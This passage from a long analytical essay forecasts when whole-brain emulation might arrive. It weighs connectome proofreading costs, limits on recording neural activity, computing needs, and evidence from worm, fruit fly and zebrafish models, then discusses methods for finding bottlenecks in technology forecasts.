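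But the model may underestimate the chance of more moderate overshoots, because it draws the level of detail independently of the time needed for neuroscience. If coarse emulations take longer to discover because they demand more understanding, low computing requirements and late breakthroughs will tend to occur together, and that combination produces a large overshoot.

A large overshoot could cause a sudden economic change, because whoever made the first emulation could immediately run many copies. They could instead run a few emulations much faster than a human thinks, to the extent that the hardware could divide the work among processors. If scanning is the last prerequisite to be met, Sandberg expects that many of these copies might come from only a few scanned brains.

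In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research advances. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Late neuroscience would allow time for those scans, but it would also give processors longer to improve.

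## Which branch limits brain emulation now

The bottleneck differs from animal to animal. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and ordinary computers can run simple models of both, but nobody has recorded the activity of all the neurons in either. For the mouse, researchers also lack a complete wiring map. For humans, they lack the map and know of no way to record more than a tiny fraction of the neurons.

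Nearly all the recent estimates come from one small group. Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in September 2025, and one of them, Schons, has since given his own dates and costs. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he calls it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. The group consulted dozens of experts, but it also wants more funding for the field. Because Schons helped write the report, his agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

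### Wiring

People who proofread a connectome look for two kinds of error in the software's tracing. In a split, the software has broken one neuron into pieces. In a merge, it has joined two neurons into one.

Tracing was the slow step in mapping the first worm connectome. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was too weak to trace the neurons, so people followed them by hand through printed images, marking them with coloured pens. The project took 15 years and covered 300 neurons.

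Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The table uses figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected for three fruit fly projects. The hours in the last two rows assume 2,000 working hours a year.

| Fruit fly project | Neurons reconstructed | Human work | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons traced in images of a whole brain, 2018 | 120 | About 1,300 hours | 11.2 |
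| Half a brain, 2020 | 22,000 | 50–100 person-years | 4.5–9 |
| Whole brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 33 person-years | About 0.5 |

Human work per neuron fell more than twentyfold in six years. The long-run trend in total cost per neuron, a tenfold fall every 17 or 18 years, does not reflect this recent acceleration.

Proofreading is still the slow step in larger brains. Schons writes that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and more branched, can take 40 hours or more. The MICrONS consortium has imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, and its software has found 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The first release of a similar block of human cortex included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

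According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain for a connectome would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 95% of the total, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be finished in about five years for about $100 million, thanks to better proofreading software, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes.

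The software is PATHFINDER, from Google Research. For each possible join between two fragments, a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons scores how much the result would look like a real neuron. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If he means an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would take about 6.5 million hours. His other figures, $1,000 and 40 hours per mouse neuron, imply a wage of $25 an hour. At that wage, proofreading would cost about $160 million. That is about as much as imaging, and together they would still cost roughly $300–550 million.

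Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper because it swells the tissue enough for a light microscope to replace an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. At that speed, about 65 microscopes running continuously could image a mouse brain in five years. But the sample was less than 1/400,000 of a mouse brain, and the 6.5 hours don't include preparing the tissue.

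A method from the non-profit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving them protein barcodes. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Technicians stain for the proteins in turn, which in effect gives each neuron a colour. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes, far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but the software mostly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours. In a test on about a 44,000th of a mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

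A project can't simply multiply these savings together, because PATHFINDER and barcodes partly solve the same problem. PATHFINDER traces neurons in greyscale images, while barcodes make tracing easier by colouring the neurons. The $100 million figure therefore looks like a target rather than an estimate. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions, because the laboratory would already own the microscopes. These estimates are closer to what the figures support, though they assume that proofreading will soon be almost automatic.

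A human connectome is much further away. At current speeds, imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Preserved tissue lasts, however, so Zanichelli and colleagues consider mammal connectomes difficult but not limited by physics the way recording is.

### Recording activity

Most neurons signal with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses. An ideal recording would capture every spike from every neuron while the animal moved freely. Zanichelli and colleagues set a threshold of 90% of an animal's neurons, recorded at the same time and in enough detail to show single spikes, but nobody has reached it in any animal.

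Electrodes detect spikes precisely, but usually from no more than a few thousand neurons near the implant. Recording from more neurons requires a microscope and an animal whose neurons carry a fluorescent sensor. The most common sensors glow when calcium enters the cell as the neuron fires. The glow outlasts the spike, and a microscope that scans a large volume may return to each cell only once or twice a second. Voltage sensors show the spikes themselves but are dim, and the strong light they need damages the cells, so recordings usually last only minutes.

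One way to compare recordings is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of times each is sampled per second. Zanichelli and colleagues count at most 200 samples per second for each neuron. The table applies this measure to some of the largest recordings they describe.

| Animal | Samples per second needed | Example of a large recording | Samples per second achieved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
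| Worm | 6 × 10⁴ | 150 neurons, 1.7 times a second | 255 | 240-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 2 × 10⁷ | 70,000 neurons, once a second | 7 × 10⁴ | 290-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 2 × 10⁷ | 25,000–33,000 neurons, 200 times a second | 5–7 × 10⁶ | 3- to 4-fold |
| Mouse | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 million neurons, twice a second | 2 × 10⁶ | 7,000-fold |
| Human | 1.7 × 10¹³ | About 100 neurons, 200 times a second | 2 × 10⁴ | 900-million-fold |

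The voltage recording suggests that complete recordings of a larval zebrafish could come fairly soon, although that experiment used a single fish with its head held still. The worm has the fewest neurons but is hard to record, because its body twists and its head swings by nearly twice its width every second.

Schons makes a similar calculation but gets the arithmetic wrong. He writes that researchers can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, which is 2 × 10⁷ samples, but he gives the result as 10⁶. Growth from his 1980s figure of about 1,000 samples a second would then be 20,000-fold, not the 1,000-fold he reports. His sampling rate also seems too high. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 samples a second for the experiment that recorded a million mouse neurons, though they mention other rates elsewhere. At 2 samples a second, the result is 2 × 10⁶ and the growth is 2,000-fold,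 which is closer to Schons's printed numbers than to the corrected ones.

The date for recording a whole mouse brain depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. The recording rate must grow 7,000-fold, or nearly four tenfold increases. It has grown about tenfold every eight or nine years since 2008, which would put the date in the late 2050s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same group (the State of Brain Emulation Report), instead describes growth since the 1980s as roughly fivefold per decade. That trend would put the date at about 2080.

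Both dates are probably too early, because the trend comes largely from recordings of neurons near the surface of the brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so even the best microscopes can't distinguish single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down. Electrodes reach deeper, but covering a whole brain with them would destroy much of it. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron in a mouse, except perhaps "neural dust", a speculative system of tiny implants that ultrasound would power and read. They call complete recordings of the human brain "permanently out of reach".

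Even a complete recording of spikes would miss the brain's chemical activity. *Neuromodulators* are substances that change how neurons respond, often over a wide area, and many of them are small proteins called *neuropeptides*. The worm's genome alone encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, but researchers have validated sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

### Computing

Computers are almost good enough for emulations that use simple model neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A current chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes four to seven chips. Schons estimates that about 20 chips would be enough for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

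Adding chips introduces communication delays, because neurons on one chip have to send signals to neurons on others. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes most of the slowdown to chips waiting for messages from one another.

In the same simulation, computing was far ahead of the data. The wiring came from an MRI scan of one author's brain, divided into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The scan indicated roughly how strongly different cubes connect, but the team had to guess the links between individual neurons. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This match is weak evidence that the neurons behave correctly, because each point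 in a brain scan averages over so many of them.

### A worm without an emulation

The worm *C. elegans* provides something close to a natural experiment on what limits brain emulation. Researchers have had its wiring since 1986, and Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times more than the worm has. If emulation needed only wiring and computing, researchers could have emulated the worm decades ago.

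The missing information was mostly about what the neurons do. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the connectome with a simulated body and produced basic crawling. But researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of a cell, so the project had to borrow figures from other species. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards food. It includes 136 of the 300 neurons, and its makers checked their single-cell models against direct electrical measurements of five of them.

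Experiments also show that the wiring map is a poor guide to how signals travel through the worm. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy. More proofreading of the map would not have revealed these differences, which arise partly because neurons also release neuropeptides that reach cells they have no synapse with.

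Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the activity of worm neurons without using the wiring between them. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions held for about 20 seconds. They extrapolated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm is imperfect evidence about larger brains. Most of its neurons seem to use graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on neuropeptides, so wiring may explain more in other animals. Worm emulation also never had a large, well-funded programme. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If somebody funded that work and it succeeded, the long delay in emulating the worm would turn out to have been partly due to a shortage of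 money. But the money would have paid for recordings and experiments, which supports the view that they were the bottleneck.

### A fly that can feed

In the fruit fly, the wiring explains much more. In 2024, Philip Shiu, who is also one of the authors of the 2025 report, and colleagues built a model from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model works as follows:

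1. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold.
2. The more synapses one neuron makes on another, the stronger its effect.
3. The sending neuron's predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the next.
4. A single number, the same for the whole brain, sets how much each synapse contributes.

The team fitted only that last number, choosing it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made one motor neuron, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

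This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it shows that wiring can reveal a lot about function. But feeding and grooming are relatively direct responses to taste or touch. The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated, while a real brain is always active. The model also has no body, learning or direct electrical connections between cells, and it treats neuromodulators such as dopamine as simple excitation. The 91% score covers only the circuits the team chose to test, so it doesn't measure how accurate the rest of the model is.

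A virtual fly can move convincingly without being any closer to an emulation. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed simulated fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real one, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies, with none of the fly's own wiring. Anyone who claims to have emulated an animal therefore needs to show that a model of its brain produces the behaviour, for example by silencing the same neuron in the model and in the animal and getting the same result. Schons thinks an emulation must include four things: the wiring, accurate neural activity, wiring that changes with activity, and some non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones. He wrote in 2026 that no existing model had all four.

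The larval zebrafish may be the next good test. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, then imaged the same fish's brain under an electron microscope. When they released the recordings in 2025, they were still proofreading the connectome, which Schons expected in 2026. Models trained on the recordings alone predict the next moment fairly well but do worse further ahead. If adding the fish's own wiring greatly improves the predictions, that will show that much of the missing information is structural.

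### How synapses change

A connectome shows a brain at one moment. In a living brain, activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over days synapses also form and disappear. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave normally for a few minutes, but it couldn't learn or form lasting memories. To behave normally for longer, it needs the rules for how activity changes synapses.

One well-known rule depends on the order of spikes. Let Δt be the time from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. In a simple version, the synapse's strength changes by

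- A × e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first, so the synapse grows stronger
- −B × e^(−|Δt|/τ) if it fires second, so the synapse grows weaker

The constants A and B set the size of the change, and τ, typically around 20 milliseconds, sets how close together the spikes must be. To estimate these constants for a real synapse, researchers need to know which neuron fired first. The largest recordings sample each cell only twice a second, which is too slow to measure this rule because spikes 20 milliseconds apart usually fall between the same two samples.

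Slower changes are also hard to measure. To learn how a week of experience alters a synapse, researchers would ideally measure its strength at the start and end of the week and record the two neurons it connects in between. Electron microscopy can't provide the first measurement, because it destroys the brain. Comparing two animals doesn't solve this, since even genetically identical worms can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest recording covered at most about a hundredth of the animal's life.

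Small errors in such a rule can accumulate. If a model makes a synapse grow 1% too much each day and nothing corrects it, after 100 days the synapse will be about 2.7 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have processes that keep synapses within bounds, and a model would have to reproduce them.

Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on these changes for the larval zebrafish, and they acknowledge that their report offers only a glimpse of the subject. Without such data, nobody can project a trend for this branch or say how close it is to ready. This branch could easily be the bottleneck for any emulation meant to run for days or years.

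### Whether structure reveals function

Nobody can record a whole human brain, so a human emulation depends on something like Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to learn the rules relating neurons' structure to their responses in small animals, then apply them to larger brains. For each neuron in the small animal, researchers would measure its shape, connections and molecules, and its responses when they stimulate it or its neighbours. They would then train a model to predict the responses from the structure.

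Some of the evidence from flies is encouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system using its wiring and the likely sign of each connection. They set the unknown parameters by training the model to detect motion in video, rather than by fitting it to neural recordings. Many of its neurons then behaved like their counterparts in real flies, including those that respond to movement in only one direction. When the team gave the model the wrong wiring or signs, it no longer matched real flies well. However, this method requires knowing what a circuit does, and few parts of the human brain have a function as easy to specify as motion detection.

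A zebrafish study also supports the idea. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled a circuit that controls eye movements, using the wiring of one fish. Although the model was very simple, it predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But the worm experiments are evidence against the idea, since signals there often took routes that the wiring doesn't show. A scan that included neuropeptides and their receptors might reveal those routes, and expansion microscopy can already map more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain.

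Researchers could test the idea much more thoroughly in flies than in mice. The fly has about 140,000 neurons and so roughly 20 billion possible pairs, too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues suggest measuring only the pairs that share a synapse, which are about 0.01% of the total, or about 2 million. This assumes that neurons that don't share a synapse hardly affect each other, which isn't true in the worm.

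Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". He thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could begin to show how much data such inference needs. That is cheap, given that every plan for a human emulation seems to depend on the answer.

### What the evidence points to

The next table gives rough waiting times for the branches. The wiring estimates start from a proofreading cost of $1,000 per mouse neuron and assume a total budget of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

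| Branch | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring, if costs keep their long-run trend | About 32 years | About 50 years |
| Wiring, if PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving holds | Affordable now | About 18 years |
| Recording every neuron | 30–55 years on past trends, but probably blocked by physics | No known method |
| Computing, with simple neurons | Ready | Nearly ready |
| Inferring function from structure | No trend | No trend |
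| Rules for synaptic change | No trend | No trend |

For the worm and the fly, the bottleneck is data about what neurons do and how their connections change. The State of Brain Emulation Report similarly names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier for the field as a whole. For a human emulation, the most likely bottleneck is the ability to infer function from structure, including the rules for synaptic change. Recording every neuron would be an alternative, but it has no forecast date, so the forecast for function depends on when that inference becomes possible. The other main candidate is wiring, because a human connectome alone could take half a century if the recent savings don't carry over from small samples to whole brains.

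This differs from Sandberg's 2014 simulation, in which hardware came last in 56% of successful runs. His model had no separate branch for recording activity, and its neuroscience branch, the second most common bottleneck, included the problem of inference. The two answers are also based on models with different amounts of detail. Schons estimates that a human model with simple neurons needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second, while the 2008 roadmap gave 10²² for a model that includes the electrical state within each cell. If the higher figure is right, computers would have to improve another thousandfold, which would take about 20 years at the recent rate, and hardware could still come last.

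If inference works, what remains for a human emulation is mostly scanning and computing on a huge scale, and more money would bring the date closer. If it fails, researchers could have a perfect map of a human brain and enough computers to run it and still not know what values to give the synapses.

Schons's forecast assumes that the first case holds, at least roughly. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. He estimates that, if that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer,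 which would move it to almost 2100 at the latest.

His budget for the human emulation looks low even by his own numbers. He allows tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation but extrapolates about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone, so scanning would have to get considerably cheaper first. He is also forecasting something easier than a copy of a particular person. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would have the general workings of a human brain without anyone's memories.

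## When the slowest branch does not set the date

If the map lists every prerequisite, each one is necessary, and the estimated dates are right, the last prerequisite to arrive sets the date. In practice, people overlook some prerequisites and find ways around others. The dates can also shift as funding changes a branch's pace or research changes how much work remains. Advanced AI could speed up some branches far more than others.

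### Alternative routes

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that electron microscopy appeared to be the only scanning method with enough resolution to show how neurons connect. A forecaster could reasonably have listed faster electron microscopes as a requirement for mapping a mouse brain. In 2015, a laboratory at MIT published expansion microscopy, which enlarges the tissue instead of increasing the microscope's resolution. Electron microscopy may still be the better choice, but faster electron microscopes are no longer required to map a mouse connectome.

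Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often wrongly conclude that a technology will fail because one part of it, as people currently imagine it, probably won't work. Suppose the currently imagined design for D needs C1, which needs B1, which needs A1. Showing that A1 is unlikely doesn't show that D is, because engineers may replace A1 with A2 or A3, or reach D by a design that uses none of these parts. For example, a skeptic could have correctly predicted that the Wright brothers' methods would never lead to birdlike flight, but it wouldn't have followed that people would never fly.

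Gwern's main historical examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which pursued several difficult methods in parallel in the expectation that at least one would work. But the Manhattan Project's three main methods of enriching uranium, which began as alternatives, ended up being used in sequence, with each plant feeding the next. The examples also come mostly from technologies that succeeded, so they show that an obstacle can be bypassed but not how often this happens.

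The AI theorist Yudkowsky describes a related mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. A forecaster lists many stages on the way to an event, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

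Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates:

- Forecasters use each stage's chance as it looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have gone well. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much several surprises would change their minds.
- They overlook other ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed stages may not have to happen.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so adding more stages pushes the answer towards zero.

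He doesn't think the second error mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters a great deal on a prerequisite map. If the forecaster marks an optional node as necessary and it is the slowest, the forecast date will be too late.

Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for alternative routes. He gave the main alternative, reviving the frozen body instead of scanning and emulating the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He also defended the general method, arguing that listing the steps makes people think about each one, which helps counter the tendency to underestimate how long plans take. He added that businesses use staged estimates to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that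 this works much better than guessing the total.

I think jefftk has the better of this as far as the method goes, because Yudkowsky's objections are to staged estimates done badly.

Listing many alternative routes can also inflate a forecast. A forecaster who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance gets about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, even if all ten are fanciful.

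A map can include alternative routes, and the forecaster then takes the earliest of their dates. This is easier if each node names a function, such as "learn the strength of each synapse", and the methods sit beneath it. Some needs are common to every route. Suppose that one route needs s and a, another needs s and b, and each letter stands for the year in which that need is met. The target's date is then

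min(max(s, a), max(s, b)) = max(s, min(a, b)).

If the target needs s and either a or b, and a is ready in 2035, b in 2060 and s in 2050, the target arrives in 2050. Adding more routes that also need s can't make that date earlier.

Gwern accepts that a single step can block a technology if the laws of physics rule out every method of doing it, or if every method is very hard. As an example, he compares two ways to produce a heavily optimised human genome. Selecting embryos over many generations depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Writing the genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so he bets on writing, even though selection had a considerable head start.

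### When effort responds

A bottleneck that everyone can see attracts money and talent, so a forecast based on its past rate of progress may predict too late a date. The historian Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), calls a lagging part of a growing system a *reverse salient*, after the military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Engineers turn the lag into specific problems and concentrate on solving them.

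One of his cases is Thomas Edison's electric system, which supplied direct current at about 110 volts. Delivering power P at voltage V through a wire of resistance R wastes R(P/V)² as heat, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. But Edison's lamps needed a low voltage, and he had no cheap way to lower a high direct voltage at the customer's end. He could economically serve only customers within a mile or so of a power station.

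Edison responded with a three-wire system that cut the copper required by more than half. Other engineers switched to alternating current, which let one transformer raise the voltage for transmission and another lower it again. The weak point was then the lack of a good alternating-current motor, until Nikola Tesla, Galileo Ferraris and several others each independently developed one in the late 1880s. In 1896 power from Niagara Falls reached Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. A forecaster who extrapolated from the progress of low-voltage direct current would have expected this much later.

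Effort doesn't always succeed so quickly. The battery was an equally obvious weakness of early electric cars, and Edison spent most of a decade developing a better one, but petrol cars still took over the market.

A simple formula shows what a response can achieve. Suppose a branch would take T years at its present speed, and after s years new money makes it k times faster. It then arrives after

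s + (T − s)/k years.

If T is 30, s is 10 and k is 2, the branch arrives in year 20 instead of year 30. The target also depends on the next slowest branch, so if that branch takes 24 years, the target arrives in year 24.

Proofreading may be a current example. It dominated Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome, and Google's software has since made it much cheaper, at least on small samples. The timing fits Hughes's account, but image recognition was also improving for other reasons, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from people targeting the bottleneck.

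Forecasters can allow for this by asking which branches money can speed up. Sandberg and Bostrom expect extra funding to expand scanning capacity and computing relatively easily, but to do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. They also doubt that companies will invest before they see solid demonstrations, a plausible path to profit, and some prospect of owning the results. If the money comes only after scientists have solved the fundamental problems, it will mostly pay for scaling up what already works. It would then shorten the scanning branch but arrive too late to speed up the slowest one.

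A slow branch can also reduce demand and funding for the others, as the roadmap warns, and researchers may drift towards work that doesn't lead to emulation. The roadmap mentions special-purpose chips for neural networks, which are expensive to develop if they have no other uses. Interest in these chips peaked in the early 1990s and revived on a large scale only when AI companies wanted them.

Slack in a faster branch gives less protection than it seems to if funders cut support for that branch. Suppose mapping the brain's wiring would take 18 years and inferring function from structure would take 25. After year 10, funders see no use for more wiring maps and cut support, which halves the rate of progress. The remaining 8 years of work now take 16, so the wiring map is finished in year 26, a year after the work on function, and becomes the bottleneck.

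### Missing nodes

A map contains only the prerequisites that somebody has thought of. If they are all necessary and their dates are right, the map gives the earliest possible date for the technology, because adding a missed prerequisite can make that date later but never earlier. An overlooked alternative route could make the date earlier, so a forecaster who has missed both can't tell whether the forecast is too early or too late.

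Many omissions are harmless, because a missing prerequisite delays the target only if it takes longer to meet than everything on the map. For example, some learned control of movement seems to reside in the spinal cord, which a brain scan would leave out. But the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, around a ten-thousandth as many as the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that including it would add a negligible load.

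The roadmap also shows how to estimate the size of an unfinished list. In 2008, scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators and were still finding new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the discoveries by year and found that the total had grown roughly linearly, perhaps with some levelling off. They then looked for an upper limit in the genome, which encodes about 800 receptors of the main type. About half are for the senses. Of the rest, 150 to 200 still had no known partner in 2003, and researchers were matching seven or eight a year. At that rate, they would finish in about 20 years and find around 50 more transmitters.

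Even this limit could miss something. Researchers had recently found that the worm *C. elegans* uses protons as a signal when it defecates, which a count of the usual receptors would not have suggested. Checking a technology map for omissions is even harder, because there is no genome to provide an independent count.

The forecaster can still add a branch labelled "other" and give it a probability and a date. Suppose the listed branches are expected to all be complete by 2055, with a standard deviation of 8 years. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the map lacks a slow prerequisite, which would be met in 2065 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, Clark's formula gives an expected date of about 2068 for the later of the two when the extra prerequisite exists. Averaging over the cases with and without it gives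 2059, and there is a 22% chance that a prerequisite missing from the map is the last to be met.

The 30% is a guess, but we can check it roughly against the map's history. Between 2008 and 2025, at least two slow prerequisites, proofreading and recording from living neurons, became separate branches. If such prerequisites keep appearing at random at the same rate, the chance that none appears in the next 17 years is e⁻², or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one. Replacing 30% with 86% moves the average date to 2066. Two cases are very little evidence, and discoveries may slow down as the map fills up. Still, this suggests an allowance of a few years is too small.

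A forecaster can also overestimate the chance of unlisted problems. In his first cryonics estimate, jefftk had so many "other" categories that their combined chance of causing failure was 75%. He later fixed this. Adding an "other" branch to every node counts the same ignorance many times, and using a single one for the whole map avoids this.

Small working versions of the technology are a better check than any of these calculations. The attempts to emulate the worm, for example, showed how much was missing besides wiring and computing.

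### Uncertain requirements

The bottleneck can change without any progress in technology if researchers learn that the target needs more or less than they thought. On the computing trend used earlier, a million dollars will buy 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2034, and ten times as many every 6.6 years after that. Suppose researchers learn to infer function from structure in 2050, and everything else is ready before then.

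| Operations per second needed | Hardware ready, $1 million budget | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2041 | Inference |
| 10²² | 2060 | Hardware |

If an experiment showed that simple model neurons are good enough, a forecaster would move from the second row to the first, even if computers had not become faster. A budget of $1 billion would also remove the hardware bottleneck, by bringing the date in the second row forward to 2041.

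Software can change the requirement too. In April 2026 the LessWrong user djbinder posted a memo on whether brain emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI. The memo estimates how many Nvidia H100 chips a human emulation needs. A straightforward program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of those updates nothing happens. The program could instead update a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

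By the memo's estimate, the straightforward program needs 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips, because they can't move data fast enough. The second program needs 10,000 to 40,000 of the same chips, and the bottleneck moves from bandwidth to memory. The lower part of the 10,000 to 40,000 range is less secure, since it assumes that the program can also drop many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model.

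Requirements can also rise. The memo notes that most estimates leave out the slow changes in synapses that allow learning, and that including them roughly doubles the memory each synapse needs. If learning depends on hundreds of kinds of molecule, the bigger problem would be scanning, which would have to detect them.

A forecaster can handle this by reporting the bottleneck separately for each plausible level. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that finding the right level early would also let researchers concentrate on it instead of having to work on several levels at once.

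### Uneven acceleration

Advanced AI could make some steps almost free while barely changing others. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design, gives the effect. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. When f is 95%, the gain can't exceed 20-fold, even if k is infinite. Wellcome put proofreading at 95% or more of the cost of a mouse connectome, so free proofreading would cut that cost at least 20-fold. Further improvements in proofreading would then save nothing.

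The memo applies this reasoning to a human emulation. It assumes that a superintelligent AI could trace neurons, correct errors and design experiments at almost no cost, and concludes that the physical work of growing cells, treating tissue and running microscopes would still take time.

The microscope estimate starts from the 2025 expansion experiment, which took 6.5 hours to image tissue that measured 0.001 cubic millimetres before expansion. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and would need roughly 900,000 years for a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Some existing microscopes record 56 times as many voxels per second, which would reduce the time to 16,000 years for one microscope, or one year for 16,000 microscopes. A three-month scan would need about four times as many.

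At present prices, 16,000 of the faster microscopes would cost up to $4 billion. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. More machines can shorten the imaging, but the memo estimates that fixing, expanding and staining the tissue would take at least several weeks regardless of spending.

Some steps also have to wait for others:

| Step | Estimated time | Why it can't go much faster |
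|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cells takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemistry, and the number of microscopes |

The memo gives a total of roughly six months if nearly everything works the first time, but says more than a year is more realistic. Its own minimums add up to seven months. These times run from the arrival of the advanced AI, so they don't give a calendar date.

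Djbinder disclosed that the memo was a collaboration with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the disclosure, the ideas are the author's own, the author edited the main text extensively, and Claude wrote most of the appendices. The appendices contain mistakes. One has a 1-millimetre block of tissue swelling to 16 centimetres per side and filling 4 litres, but a sixteenfold expansion would give 1.6 centimetres and about 4 millilitres. The same appendix allows 6.5 hours to image a cubic millimetre, when even the faster microscopes would need almost five days. Neither mistake affects the figure of 16,000 microscopes.

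That figure depends on the memo's assumption that engineers can combine the speed of the faster microscopes with the resolution of the slower ones. The faster ones aren't yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. If the speed gain were tenfold instead of 56-fold, a one-year scan would need about 90,000 microscopes. Repeated staining to identify more molecules would multiply that number again.

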